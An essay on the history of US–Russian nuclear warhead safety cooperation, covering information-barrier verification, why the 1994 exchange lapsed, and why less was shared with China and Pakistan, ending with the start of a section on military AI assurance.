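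#### The history of Soviet nuclear tests

The largest known transfer of Russian nuclear history in this period took place outside the exchange, under a contract with the Defense Special Weapons Agency, part of the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1996, in *U.S. Paid Russian Scientists to Write Soviet Arms History*, that Alexander Tchernyshev, a physicist at VNIIEF, and about 200 other Russians had written a 2,000-page account of 715 Soviet nuclear tests. Work began in December 1992, two years before the governments signed the 1994 agreement.

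The Pentagon paid $288,501 for the chapters. It insisted on paying the scientists directly, and each author received about $500. These payments made up roughly a third of the fee, and the rest went on taxes and expenses. The chapters covered the first Soviet bomb in 1949, the hydrogen bomb test of 1953, a 1954 test involving ground troops, and the effects of hundreds of explosions on people and the environment. The United States had spent heavily during the Cold War trying to learn such things from a distance.

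Experts told the newspaper that the history would help the Pentagon monitor future tests. A reliable record of an old explosion lets specialists check their instruments' readings against what happened, so they can better interpret the next signal.

Both parties denied that the authors had revealed weapon designs. The agency said it had neither requested nor received design information. Tchernyshev said the material was "sensitive" but contained no state secrets, and that it had gone through Russian declassification. Viktor Mikhailov, the Minister of Atomic Energy, had approved the project and taken part in it. Outsiders cannot check these statements by the buyer and the seller, because the two countries agreed to keep most of the text confidential so that it would not help others build weapons. But the newspaper saw a ten-page outline, and its description of the contents is consistent with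 the denials.

### What visitors might have taken home

Russian security officials had grounds for suspicion even if they never saw Clinton's directive. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia blamed the Federal Security Service's harder line on "nuclear tourism" and profiteering. He also mentioned broken promises to the Russians, so he was partly criticising his own side. To the security service, a visitor with no clear technical task at a closed laboratory might well have looked like someone collecting information.

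American auditors had similar worries about visitors to the United States. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) covers visits from 1994 to 1996. The Department of Energy required background checks on visitors from countries it considered sensitive, including Russia and China. According to the magazine Government Executive (1997), the laboratories received 2,237 visitors from Russia in those years and obtained checks on 451, about one in five. Los Alamos and Sandia, which had begun using a partial exemption in 1994 to save money and time, checked only about 5 percent of visitors from sensitive countries. Some unchecked visitors had suspected links to foreign intelligence.

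The department accepted GAO's recommendations but thought GAO had overstated the value of background checks. It had a point about Russian weapon scientists. Anyone from VNIIEF plainly worked for the Russian state and would presumably have to report on the trip, so a background check could not have added much.

GAO's findings about the topics of visits are more worrying. The department was supposed to review any visit that involved sensitive but unclassified topics, yet it had no clear criteria for recognising such visits. The laboratories identified 72 of them. GAO found others that may have qualified but apparently went ahead without review, on topics such as inertial confinement fusion, which is used in both energy and weapons research, and the detection of nuclear tests. Clinton's directive approved both topics for work with Russia, but each visit still had to be checked.

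Laboratories also made simple mistakes. One left boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway that foreign visitors could use. Another sent 11 foreign nationals a newsletter containing classified information.

### Did secrets leak?

That newsletter is the closest thing to a documented leak, but GAO's summary does not connect it with Russia or the 1994 agreement. The summary, the National Research Council's chapter and Hecker's roundtable do not report any leak of classified information under the agreement.

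The lack of public reports of a serious leak through the warhead exchange is some evidence that nobody found one. Many in Congress distrusted the laboratories, and the Cox Committee's 1999 report on Chinese espionage gave critics reason to look for a Russian case as well. Such a discovery would have been hard to keep out of the debate.

But it cannot show that nothing leaked. A secret can be copied without its owner noticing, and an agency that does notice may classify the discovery. In 1988, before the exchange began, GAO told Congress that it "could not determine if sensitive or classified information has been lost" through foreign visits. GAO had little confidence in the laboratories' controls and was still finding problems with them in 1997.

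There is less evidence from the Russian side, mainly Olga Vorontsova's guarded remarks about the early contacts. A count of leaks would also miss what listeners inferred, such as Ruminer's suspicion about Russian corrosion, because they could infer it without any speaker breaking a rule.

### Did cooperation help to preserve Russian weapons?

Even if both sides kept their secrets, American money and joint research may have helped Russia maintain its warheads and its workforce of weapon designers. Lev Ryabev of Minatom more or less conceded this in recollections that Hecker collected between 2012 and 2015. He said that joint physics research had been good for the scientists who looked after Russia's weapons.

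Paine made a broader criticism in his interview, which dates from 2019 or later. He thought Russia's main problem in the 1990s was that its military industry had too much power over civilian society and a weak new parliament, and that the United States had responded by making weapons laboratories its main partners. He asked "what kind of lasting political change did it lead to?", and noted that by the early 2000s Vladimir Putin was promising the Russian weapons complex a full recovery. Paine was criticising cooperation between the laboratories as a whole and did not single out joint physics. He also did not want to abandon the Russian scientists, who he thought deserved better than having to farm potatoes.

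Clinton's directive treats the competence of the people responsible for Russian warheads as an American interest. Ryabev's worry about who would recognise dangerous changes in ageing weapons supports this view. If Russia was going to keep thousands of warheads anyway, it was better for the United States that the people in charge of them understood them.

Paine, who had held clearances for secret nuclear information, would not have accepted all of this. He argued that the United States did not need cutting-edge weapons research to maintain designs it had already tested. He thought the Clinton administration funded such research largely to stop the American laboratories from opposing a test ban. If he was right about American warheads, the same reasoning should apply to Russian ones, and keeping old warheads safe would be a poor reason for joint experiments with magnetic fields.

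How well the directive's answer works depends on the type of research. A study of how explosive ages can improve safety by showing whether it has become easier to set off by accident, but it can also have military value by showing whether the explosive will still work as intended. The same measurements may serve both purposes, so Americans could not help with one and withhold the other. Work on magnetised plasma has no such direct connection with accidents. It contributed to safety mainly by keeping experienced people employed at the laboratories, where they could examine a faulty warhead but also design a new one.

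This weakens the case for joint physics more than the case for the warhead exchange. Most of the physics took place in the lab-to-lab programs and under the Moscow Protocol, while the 1994 agreement focused on dismantlement, storage, transport and the control of information. The Russian weapons program also probably would not have collapsed without American help. American scientists told the National Research Council's committee that their Russian colleagues were far more committed to their own institutes' work than to the joint projects. American contracts probably helped some designers keep their jobs during the worst years, but the Russian government could pay them itself once it had money again.

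## Why did the exchange end?

The 1994 agreement ended because the two governments did not renew it when its second five-year term ran out in 2005. The people who worked under it still disagree about why. Most of their explanations go back to 2000, when the governments extended and widened the agreement.

### What the 2000 renewal added

Bukharin, in *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material*, dates the extension to a US–Russian summit in 2000. (Hafemeister puts it in 2001, but five years from then would have carried the agreement into 2006.)

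Paul White of Los Alamos told Hecker that the governments also agreed, "in a deliberately ambiguous statement", to cooperate on warhead dismantlement. The agreement already covered safety and security during dismantlement, but the new statement let the laboratories do much more work on "transparency", meaning ways for one country to confirm that the other had taken a warhead apart.

Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF remembered the new wording differently, as permission for scientific and technical cooperation. Both accounts may be right, because the wording was vague enough for each government to sign while expecting something different. This put off an argument that came back later.

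The laboratories had been working on transparency since 1995, when Russia broke off government talks on the subject. According to Bukharin, they had placed dozens of contracts, and by 2001 this work was part of the warhead exchange. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF counted close to 50 projects at his institute alone.

Some of the ideas were simple. Russian engineers needed to prove that they had destroyed a warhead's explosive without revealing its shape. They put the explosive behind a screen, placed a plain metal plate behind the explosive, and cut through the explosive and the plate with a water jet. The inspectors then examined only the cut plate.

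### How an information barrier works

It is harder to prove that a closed container holds part of a warhead. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector outside the container can pick up. But a good detector reveals too much, because a specialist can use the gamma rays to work out the plutonium's composition, how long ago it was purified, a lower limit on its mass, and something about the thickness of the material around it.

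An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that lets the detector take this reading while showing the inspector only whether the object meets an agreed criterion. In the designs Bukharin describes, it works roughly like this:

1. The two countries agree on a few yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the object contains more than 500 grams of plutonium.
2. The inspectors pass through a metal detector, so that they cannot bring in electronics of their own.
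3. Detectors measure the closed container from a fixed distance for a fixed time. If an operator adjusted the distance to get the best reading, anyone watching could estimate the size of the object.
4. A computer inside a shielded enclosure calculates the results and compares them with the criteria.
5. Only the answers leave the enclosure, as a green or red light for each criterion.
6. The computer's memory loses the measurements when the power goes off, and a "watchdog" circuit cuts the power if anyone opens a hatch.

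Neither country has much reason to trust such a machine. The host may fear a hidden transmitter if the inspectors built it. The inspectors may fear that the host, if it built the machine or was left alone with it overnight, added a hidden switch that makes every item pass. Designers therefore use simple computers and software that both sides can check line by line, and the two countries can keep the machine between inspections in storage that needs a key from each to open.

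Inspectors also need to see the machine working. MacArthur (2000) describes the barrier as a series of shells around the secret data and points out that a shell nobody can open is hard to authenticate. The machine therefore has an open mode, in which inspectors can watch it measure ordinary material and read the actual numbers.

#### Los Alamos, August 2000

American scientists demonstrated a working system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. They measured a real pit from an American warhead, whose details were secret. Bukharin lists six criteria:

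| Property | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Its characteristic gamma rays stand clearly above the background |
| The plutonium is weapon-grade | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
| There is enough of it | More than 500 grams |
| It is metal | Less than 10 percent plutonium oxide |
| It is not new | Purified before 1 January 1997 |
| It is symmetrical | Readings on all sides within 15 percent of the average |

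The team began in open mode with two unclassified samples, an uneven stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then closed the system and measured the pit. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the two samples, the oxide, for a second measurement in closed mode, to check that the lights still matched what they had seen earlier. The Americans also showed that the system shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and finally let the Russians examine the equipment.

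*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the system confirmed the pit's declared weapon-grade characteristics without releasing classified information. This was a technical success, but a limited one. The United States had already published the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams, so the Russians learned nothing new from a green light for mass. The threshold was also low enough that a ball of old weapon-grade plutonium weighing slightly over 500 grams would presumably have passed, even if it had never been in a warhead.

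Engineers could have made the test stricter by comparing an object's whole radiation pattern with that of a known warhead. That would have required proving that the known warhead was genuine and storing, between inspections, a recording that contained secrets. Bukharin writes that work on this approach lost priority after 1999, partly for these reasons.

### Why transparency came closer to secret facts

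Livermore's specialists could recommend a solvent for stuck explosive without knowing anything about Russian warheads, and the Russians could use it without telling them anything. Much of the safety work could likewise be done without sharing information about warheads. Transparency work can't be done this way, because the host might be cheating and the inspector needs evidence about the host's own warhead.

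The two countries also classified different facts. The United States had declassified the composition of its weapon-grade plutonium in 1964, while Russian law still classified the composition of Russia's. Hafemeister writes that Russia planned to blend its plutonium before allowing measurements of it. He also reports a Russian fear that transparency would let the stronger party spy on the weaker one. The fear was understandable, because Americans had visited Russian nuclear sites far more often than Russians had visited American ones.

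This problem may explain why the Russian authorities refused Voznyuk's proposal for joint computer modelling of dismantlement. His institute did develop a scenario for dismantling a warhead under observation, with a model that could help train inspectors.

Voznyuk said that the exchange was meant for non-sensitive areas but had begun to move into more sensitive ones, and that in transparency work "you have to get specific". A model used for training can have invented numbers, but one that helps engineers decide where to put detectors needs real ones, such as how long a warhead spends in each room and what leaves the room afterwards. The authorities also turned down the transparency work on dismantled warheads.

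### The competing explanations

The American specialists mostly blame a loss of focus. Greg Mann of Sandia said that the Americans "took our eye off the ball" by loading the program with other projects. His colleague Richard Smith recalled that a large influx of funding around 2000, much of it for arms control and nonproliferation, brought in the other Department of Energy laboratories. Another Sandia engineer, Robert Huelskamp, complained that these funds paid the Russian laboratories but not the American ones, and that Washington pushed the program towards smaller projects.

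White agreed that the exchange had become entangled with other programs. The United States was helping to pay for a plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals, and wanted to know what Russia would put in it. Specialists began using the warhead exchange to study ways to monitor the store, although White thought some of this work belonged under Nunn-Lugar.

Counter-terrorism was another addition. Alexei Sokovishin of VNIIA said attention shifted to it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of this work was close to the original purpose, since Vorontsova named the threat of a terrorist insider among the reasons for the agreement. Other work was further from it, such as the systems for finding nuclear material in luggage listed by Andrey Sviridov, also of VNIIA, which do not make stored warheads safer or more secure.

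Vorontsova saw the same drift from the Russian side, as institutes that did not design weapons joined in and some proposals began to look like job-creation schemes for the closed cities. She said this worried Rosatom, the agency that had replaced Minatom in 2004, and contributed to the decision not to renew.

There is plenty of evidence that the program spread out, but less evidence that this ended it. Four of the six people who make this argument to Hecker worked at Sandia, which had led the early safety work and had the most to lose when other laboratories joined. Huelskamp also said that support from the two defence ministries began to break down in 2000, yet both countries' military agencies took part in TOBOS, the warhead-monitoring trials, in the following years. German Smirnov of VNIIA recalled that specialists in both countries had wanted to expand the agreement considerably.

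According to Hecker, many Americans instead see the lapse as part of a general tightening of Russian security. Vorontsova accepted that stricter security played some part. The best evidence comes from Voznyuk, who said that "the politicians" had told his side in 2003 not to sign any new contracts. If that instruction covered all the Russian laboratories, someone in Moscow had largely given up on the agreement two years before it expired.

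It may not have covered them all. Vorontsova remembered contracts becoming smaller and more sensitive as 2005 approached, which suggests VNIIEF was still signing some. She also said Russia had supported extending the agreement as a way to continue scientific cooperation, so the Russian government may have wanted a different kind of exchange rather than an end to exchanges.

Some Russians blame new American demands over liability, meaning who pays if something goes wrong. Vorontsova said that the United States proposed two additional documents in 2006, one on liability and one on intellectual property, and that the legal discussion took a long time while the laboratories still had no basis for new contracts. The Americans had some reason to ask, because the waiver in the 1994 agreement did not mention accidents during contract work, and the laboratories were doing a lot of contract work by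 then.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. A document proposed in 2006 cannot have caused an agreement to lapse in 2005, though it may well have prevented a revival. Jerry Freedman, who managed scientific cooperation for the Department of Energy, had noticed concern about liability by October 2002. But he was mainly describing work under the Moscow Protocol, which also suffered because the Russians wanted a more formal agreement between governments.

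Money mattered less to the Russians by then. Yuri Barmakov of VNIIA said his institute's finances had improved and its interest had shifted to scientific problems. By the time this shift was obvious, in the early 2000s, contacts were already slowing, which he regretted. He did not say that VNIIA wanted to leave, but an institute that can pay its own staff has less reason to put up with foreign paperwork, and its government has less reason to overrule a worried security officer. On the American side, Freedman saw both the funding and the list of permitted topics shrink by the start of fiscal year 2003.

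Finally, the exchange may have ended because it had achieved its aims. Vorontsova said the program had "exhausted itself" by the standard of its 1990s aims. This is fairly convincing for transport, since the large-scale return of warheads to Russia was over. It is much less convincing for dismantlement, on which the two sides had held only one safety workshop, and for the safety of ageing warheads, which requires continuing work.

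None of this testimony comes from the officials who let the agreement lapse, so any ranking of the causes is partly guesswork, but the order of events makes some more likely than others. The Russian refusals and the 2003 instruction came before the expiry, when the projects were moving closer to secret information and the laboratories needed the money less. The American legal documents came afterwards. Most likely, Russian officials grew uneasy about the transparency work and stopped giving approvals. The agreement then expired by default, without anyone having to decide to end it, and the dispute over liability probably kept the two sides from starting again.

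### Did it end in 2005 or 2009?

The agreement lost its legal force in 2005, but some work continued. Jose Saloio of Sandia said there were no new projects by 2006 and that his side had wrapped everything up in an orderly way by 2009. An end date between 2005 and 2009 may mark the end of one laboratory's last contract.

Some joint work from these years had a different origin. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes three days of tests at Sarov in June 2009, which completed a contract between American and Russian laboratories. VNIIEF had built its own measuring system with an information barrier, using three criteria instead of six. In *AVNG*, Morag Smith traces the system to the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and notes that the United States paid for it.

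The system stood in a secure area, so the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site. They followed the tests by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular moments. Each morning they also handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video.

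The lights showed the correct result for plutonium samples of up to 3.5 kilograms, and for a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The Russians simulated a warhead part instead of measuring a real one, by filling in a groove that marked the container as unclassified. Nine years earlier, the Americans at Los Alamos had measured a real pit with Russians present.

### The legal position since

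Sokovishin said that work with Sandia became more complicated after the lapse because there was no intergovernmental agreement. Freedman recalled that cooperation under the Moscow Protocol had shrunk to annual meetings, where specialists presented papers and exchanged ideas without contracts.

In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, wrote to Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Kiriyenko proposed dropping the wording the governments had added in 2000 and preparing a separate agreement on basic and applied research. (Hecker's roundtable calls Kiriyenko prime minister, a post he had held ten years earlier.)

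The United States and Russia signed an agreement on nuclear and energy-related research in Vienna in September 2013. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States and ends reactor conversion* (2016) notes that it had an annex on intellectual property, one of the subjects that had held up the talks after 2006. But the agreement did not replace the warhead exchange. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from US nuclear cooperation*, it covered peaceful uses of nuclear energy, including nuclear security.

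The 2013 agreement was in normal use for only a few months. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States suspended cooperation on nuclear energy. The Stanley Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015), by the Moscow analyst Anton Khlopkov, says that the crisis put the agreement on hold and froze exchanges between the two countries' nuclear scientists. Russia also told the United States that it would not extend most joint nuclear security projects on its territory beyond 2014.

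Russia formally suspended the research agreement on 5 October 2016. Reuters' *Russia Suspends Another Nuclear and Energy Agreement With the U.S* (2016) describes the suspension as a countermeasure to American sanctions over Ukraine. On the same day Russia terminated a separate agreement on converting research reactors to less dangerous fuel, so it presumably meant to suspend the research agreement rather than end it.

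The Russian government said in a note, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, that cooperation could resume "when this becomes justified in terms of the overall context of relations". President Clinton had set much the same condition in his 1996 directive.

It is unclear whether the United States and Russia have any channel for discussing warhead safety in late 2026. The 1994 agreement cannot provide one, and the 2013 agreement covers peaceful uses, so it would be a poor basis even if Russia lifted its suspension. The two governments could still discuss an accident through diplomats or military officers without a research agreement, and might not announce it.

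## Why did the United States share more with Russia than with China or Pakistan?

In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories were also in contact with China's weapon designers, but the two sides never discussed how to dismantle a warhead safely. Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, did not get help with its warheads comparable to what Russia received. Both countries had much less experience handling such weapons than Russia, and an accident in either could have looked like an attack.

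*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) asks why a country that knows how to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions would withhold that knowledge from another nuclear power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases. Most earlier explanations concern the sender's motives, such as fear of spreading nuclear weapons or of looking soft on a rival. Ding argues that sharing also depends on whether the sender can share the technology without giving away secrets. That depends on how complex the technology is and how much technical cooperation already exists.

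| Recipient | Technology | Existing technical cooperation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

A government can share a basic technology with a rival it barely talks to, but Ding thinks sharing a complex one requires engineers on both sides to have worked together for some time.

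### A lock that a speech could explain

His main example is the permissive action link, or coded lock. In its simplest form, it is a switch in the weapon's arming circuit that stays open until someone enters the right code. It can stop a rogue officer, or a thief without the code, from arming the weapon, but it offers no protection if a truck carrying the weapon catches fire.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons, and told the Soviets about the idea in meetings and in a speech that John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave at a symposium in Michigan in December 1962.

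That was enough because the early locks were simple. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans had put a coded switch in the arming circuit, they could design their own without seeing an American lock or showing Americans a Soviet weapon. Other countries could read the speech too, but knowing the idea of a lock wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American advice contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

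### Why later locks were harder to share

Later American locks shut down after a few wrong codes. Designers also built them deep into the warhead so that a thief could not easily bypass them. To fit such a lock, an engineer has to know how the weapon gets its power, how its firing signals travel and where there is room for it.

Some of the necessary knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. An engineer who has handled many locks may know that a certain connector works loose after years of vibration, but may never have written this in a manual. Other engineers usually learn such things by working alongside that engineer and asking questions.

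Between rivals, those questions are risky for both sides. If a Russian engineer asks why an American lock has a second switch, the American may have to disclose a way to defeat the first to answer honestly. If the American asks where the lock will be installed, the Russian cannot answer without describing a Russian warhead. The recipient may also suspect that a foreign lock contains a hidden means of disabling its weapons.

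According to Ding, long cooperation makes such conversations possible because scientists come to trust one another enough to share tacit knowledge without disclosing sensitive information. The long wait for the dismantlement workshop at Sarov fits this explanation well. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without* (2025) likewise concludes from the history of these locks that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

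### What crossed to Russia

Ding treats the 1994 agreement as a case in which the United States transferred complex safety and security technologies, including access-control technology, to Russia. The agreement excluded features built into warheads in service, so the access-control technology should not be taken to include modern American weapon locks. An advanced lock would also have had trouble passing the 1996 directive's test on military performance.

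"Access control" can also mean equipment that controls who may enter a room and records when they did. The agreement clearly allowed such equipment, which can be complex but requires far less knowledge of the warhead than a built-in lock does. It is therefore weaker evidence for Ding's argument about tacit knowledge.

American specialists discussed damaged warheads, stuck explosive and the monitoring of warheads in storage (the AMIS experiments) with their Russian counterparts, but worked mainly on nuclear material and treaty monitoring with the Chinese. Entry-control equipment is a less clear difference, because the United States also contributed some to a joint project in China.

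### China asks for locks

China first asked for help with locks well before Ding's case begins. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the contacts to July 1978, when a Chinese scientific delegation visited Los Alamos. The delegation included Yang Fujia, a Fudan University physicist whose ties to China's weapons program were not widely known. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director who by then ran General Atomics, to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse.

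Agnew's hosts asked him for help with permissive action links. He passed the request on, but Department of Energy officials told him that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. He thought this very short-sighted, and in 2007 he was still saying, "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this."

The officials' legal argument is hard to follow. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts any state that tested before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested in 1964. According to Ding, the United States shared safety and security technology with France, which did not join the treaty until 1992. Perhaps the officials read the treaty very cautiously, or perhaps they used it as a convenient reason to refuse. The account comes from Agnew's recollections, so the officials' full reasoning may have been better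 than it sounds.

By 1994 American specialists had more reason to worry about Chinese warheads. In a paper for the Department of Energy that May, Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", so if the explosive went off at a single point, it might set off a significant nuclear explosion. China also did not appear to use the less sensitive explosives that reduce the danger from fires and falls.

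In October 1994, Hecker led a delegation to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. His hosts were particularly interested in "intrinsic" weapon safety and security, meaning features built into the weapon. On his return, he recommended cooperation on basic science, converting defence work to civilian uses, nonproliferation and weapon safety.

The visit also illustrates the danger of helping with safety. The Chinese said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and they conducted one at Lop Nur that same week without telling their guests. Hecker cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who writes that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads. China did not claim to have demonstrated the less sensitive explosives until July 1996. An American who advised on safety in 1994 could not have been sure whether he was helping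 China make its warheads safer or more advanced.

### The program that Washington allowed

The State Department had already authorised a laboratory program in July 1994, but for a much narrower purpose. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, writes that the department suggested starting with arms control and nonproliferation and adding other subjects case by case. She describes an oversight group with members from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the arms control agency and two White House offices. Each country paid for its own contributions, and no American money went to China.

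Workshops with China began in 1996. The main project was a demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing. It showed how to protect and track nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese provided the site, the material and the measuring equipment. The Americans provided sensors, accounting software and a computer for controlling entry and displaying alarms. This was basic physical protection, which China could adapt to its own sites without telling the Americans anything about its warheads.

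China refused some proposals too. In 1996 the Americans suggested a joint study of the seismic signals from mining, which can resemble those from a small nuclear test. The institute that had analysed China's tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out the power of past explosions. Soviet specialists had faced a similar problem in the Joint Verification Experiment, and they and the Americans had solved it by filtering the signal. Prindle does not mention any attempt to find such a solution with the Chinese.

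Hecker thought the narrow scope damaged the relationships that had made the program possible. Civilian institutes joined, and the American weapon scientists lost close contact with their Chinese counterparts. He and his colleagues hoped that a few years of successful work on approved subjects would build enough trust to move on to weapon safety.

### The Cox Committee report

Exchanges with China had less time to develop. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had secret information about American warheads, including the W-88, which American submarines carry.

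In January 1999 the committee finished a classified report concluding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March the New York Times reported the suspected theft, and the government announced that it had fired a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. The government never charged Lee with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker still regards his security violations as egregious.

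A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed in April 1999 that China had obtained American warhead secrets by spying, and that this had probably accelerated its warhead work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. A Stanford University group went further, saying that the Cox report contained factual errors and unwarranted conclusions.

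*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the committee accused China of using the laboratory program to gather intelligence. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from Livermore, replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. Livermore was defending its own work, but Prindle had described much the same controls in 1998, before anyone made the accusation. The workshops also cannot have been the source of the informant's documents, because he came forward in 1995, before the first workshops were held. The dates do not rule out the earlier visits, which went back to 1978, as a source.

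Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) says the program was cancelled after the committee's allegations. Hecker gives a more specific account, in which American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact and the Chinese government broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

#### Two words that nobody would sign

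In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he would like to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the weapons program, first wanted an American letter confirming that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian insisted on both, apparently because the Cox report had led many Chinese people to believe that their own weapon scientists were thieves.

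Civilian work did resume, and American specialists helped to protect radioactive material at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. But the weapon designers mostly did not take part. The approved subjects had little to do with most of the work at Hu's academy, where, he pointed out, only about 100 of the 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material.

Even the civilian contacts have since shrunk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, says that strategic competition has derailed official US–Chinese work on nuclear security (NTI 2026). The nonprofit helped hold an unofficial meeting of experts near Beijing in July 2026.

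### Pakistan

Ding's explanation and the older ones are hardest to separate in the case of Pakistan. Pakistan had no program like the ones the American laboratories ran with Russia and China, so Pakistani and American engineers had had little chance to build trust. Its arsenal was also small, so a foreign engineer who learned where the weapons were, or how guards moved them, would have had information that could help an enemy destroy them all.

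The legal objection to sharing with Pakistan was much stronger than the objection to sharing with China. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so it counts as a country without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American lock might not help Pakistan build a bomb, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that it would help Pakistan control one, which the treaty also forbids.

Sharing with Pakistan also carried the risk that it would pass the technology on. In early 2004, just after the period Ding's case covers, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program, admitted selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A warhead lock would be less useful to those countries than the equipment he sold, but advice on fitting one might include details of how a warhead works.

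### Does safety help encourage risk?

Ding lists several reasons governments might not want to share even when they can. Helping a new nuclear power could look like approval and encourage other countries to seek nuclear weapons. Politicians may also face a political backlash at home for helping a rival, as the Clinton administration did over China.

Another worry is that a country with safer weapons will take more risks with them. A government that does not trust every officer who might handle its warheads may keep them in a central store, apart from the missiles. If it gets good locks for the weapons themselves, it may feel able to give complete weapons to its field units. Suppose each lock makes unauthorised use of a deployed weapon ten times less likely, but the government deploys 20 times as many weapons in response. The overall risk of unauthorised use would then double. More weapons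 would also travel by road, where they could crash or burn, and locks do not prevent such accidents.

The argument depends on what the country would have done without the locks. If it was going to deploy the weapons in a crisis anyway, refusing to help would only leave them unlocked. Agnew evidently thought unauthorised use was the greater danger. For a small arsenal in storage, like the one Pakistan was starting to build, it is at least as plausible that the greater danger was that locks would encourage deployment. That objection applied less to Moscow, which already had many weapons in the field.

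### How far does the comparison support Ding?

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so do several others. Both recipients that got what they wanted were governments in Moscow, with by far the largest arsenal outside the United States. The results would be the same if Washington simply helped the country that could do it the most damage. Hecker also notes that Americans and Russians worked together as peers, whereas China had much more to learn. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and China about 45. A country that is far ahead of another can expect less in return for its help and has more to fear from giving it.

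The United States was also the sender in all four cases, so they cannot show whether Russia, for example, follows the same pattern. Hecker found that Russian and Chinese weapon institutes began working together in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, and his 1994 paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks. If it had, either the Russians trusted the Chinese unusually quickly or a complex lock is easier to share than Ding thinks. But the suggestion of Russian help was an American guess, and Hecker gives no evidence that settles it.

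The biggest difficulty with Ding's attempt to look beyond motives is that they did much to determine how far technical cooperation went. Cooperation with China stayed limited largely because the State Department had restricted it and because, according to Hecker, most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to missile and nuclear programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The American government was suspicious of Russia too, but it was more afraid of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal, so it let the laboratories go ahead and paid for much of the work.

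Cooperation still mattered. Hecker had senior officials' political support in 1994 but still thought he needed years of easier work before the two sides could discuss weapon safety. The Russian program took about eight years to get from the first visits to the dismantlement workshop. The Chinese program had been running for about four when it ended, so even with a friendlier Congress it might not have reached weapon safety by 1999. This supports Ding's view that political willingness is not enough, though Hecker is not a neutral source, because he spent much of his career promoting this sort of cooperation.

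China's case does not show whether concern about tacit knowledge limited what the United States shared. In the same few years, the Americans shared vault protection with China but not weapon locks. The political relationship was the same for both, so the difference must have something to do with the technology. Locks are more complex than vault sensors, but they also reveal more about a weapon and do more to make it usable. An official who only wanted to avoid strengthening China's arsenal would therefore also have shared vault protection and withheld locks.

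## Which military AI assurance methods could be shared under the same tests?

Suppose an air force wants to give its drone operators a model that finds and labels vehicles in the video, for example as tanks, trucks or ambulances. The operator decides what to do next. If the model labels an ambulance as a tank and the operator believes it, people may die, and the other side may think the attack was deliberate. Before using the model, the air force needs good reason to believe that this will hardly ever happen.

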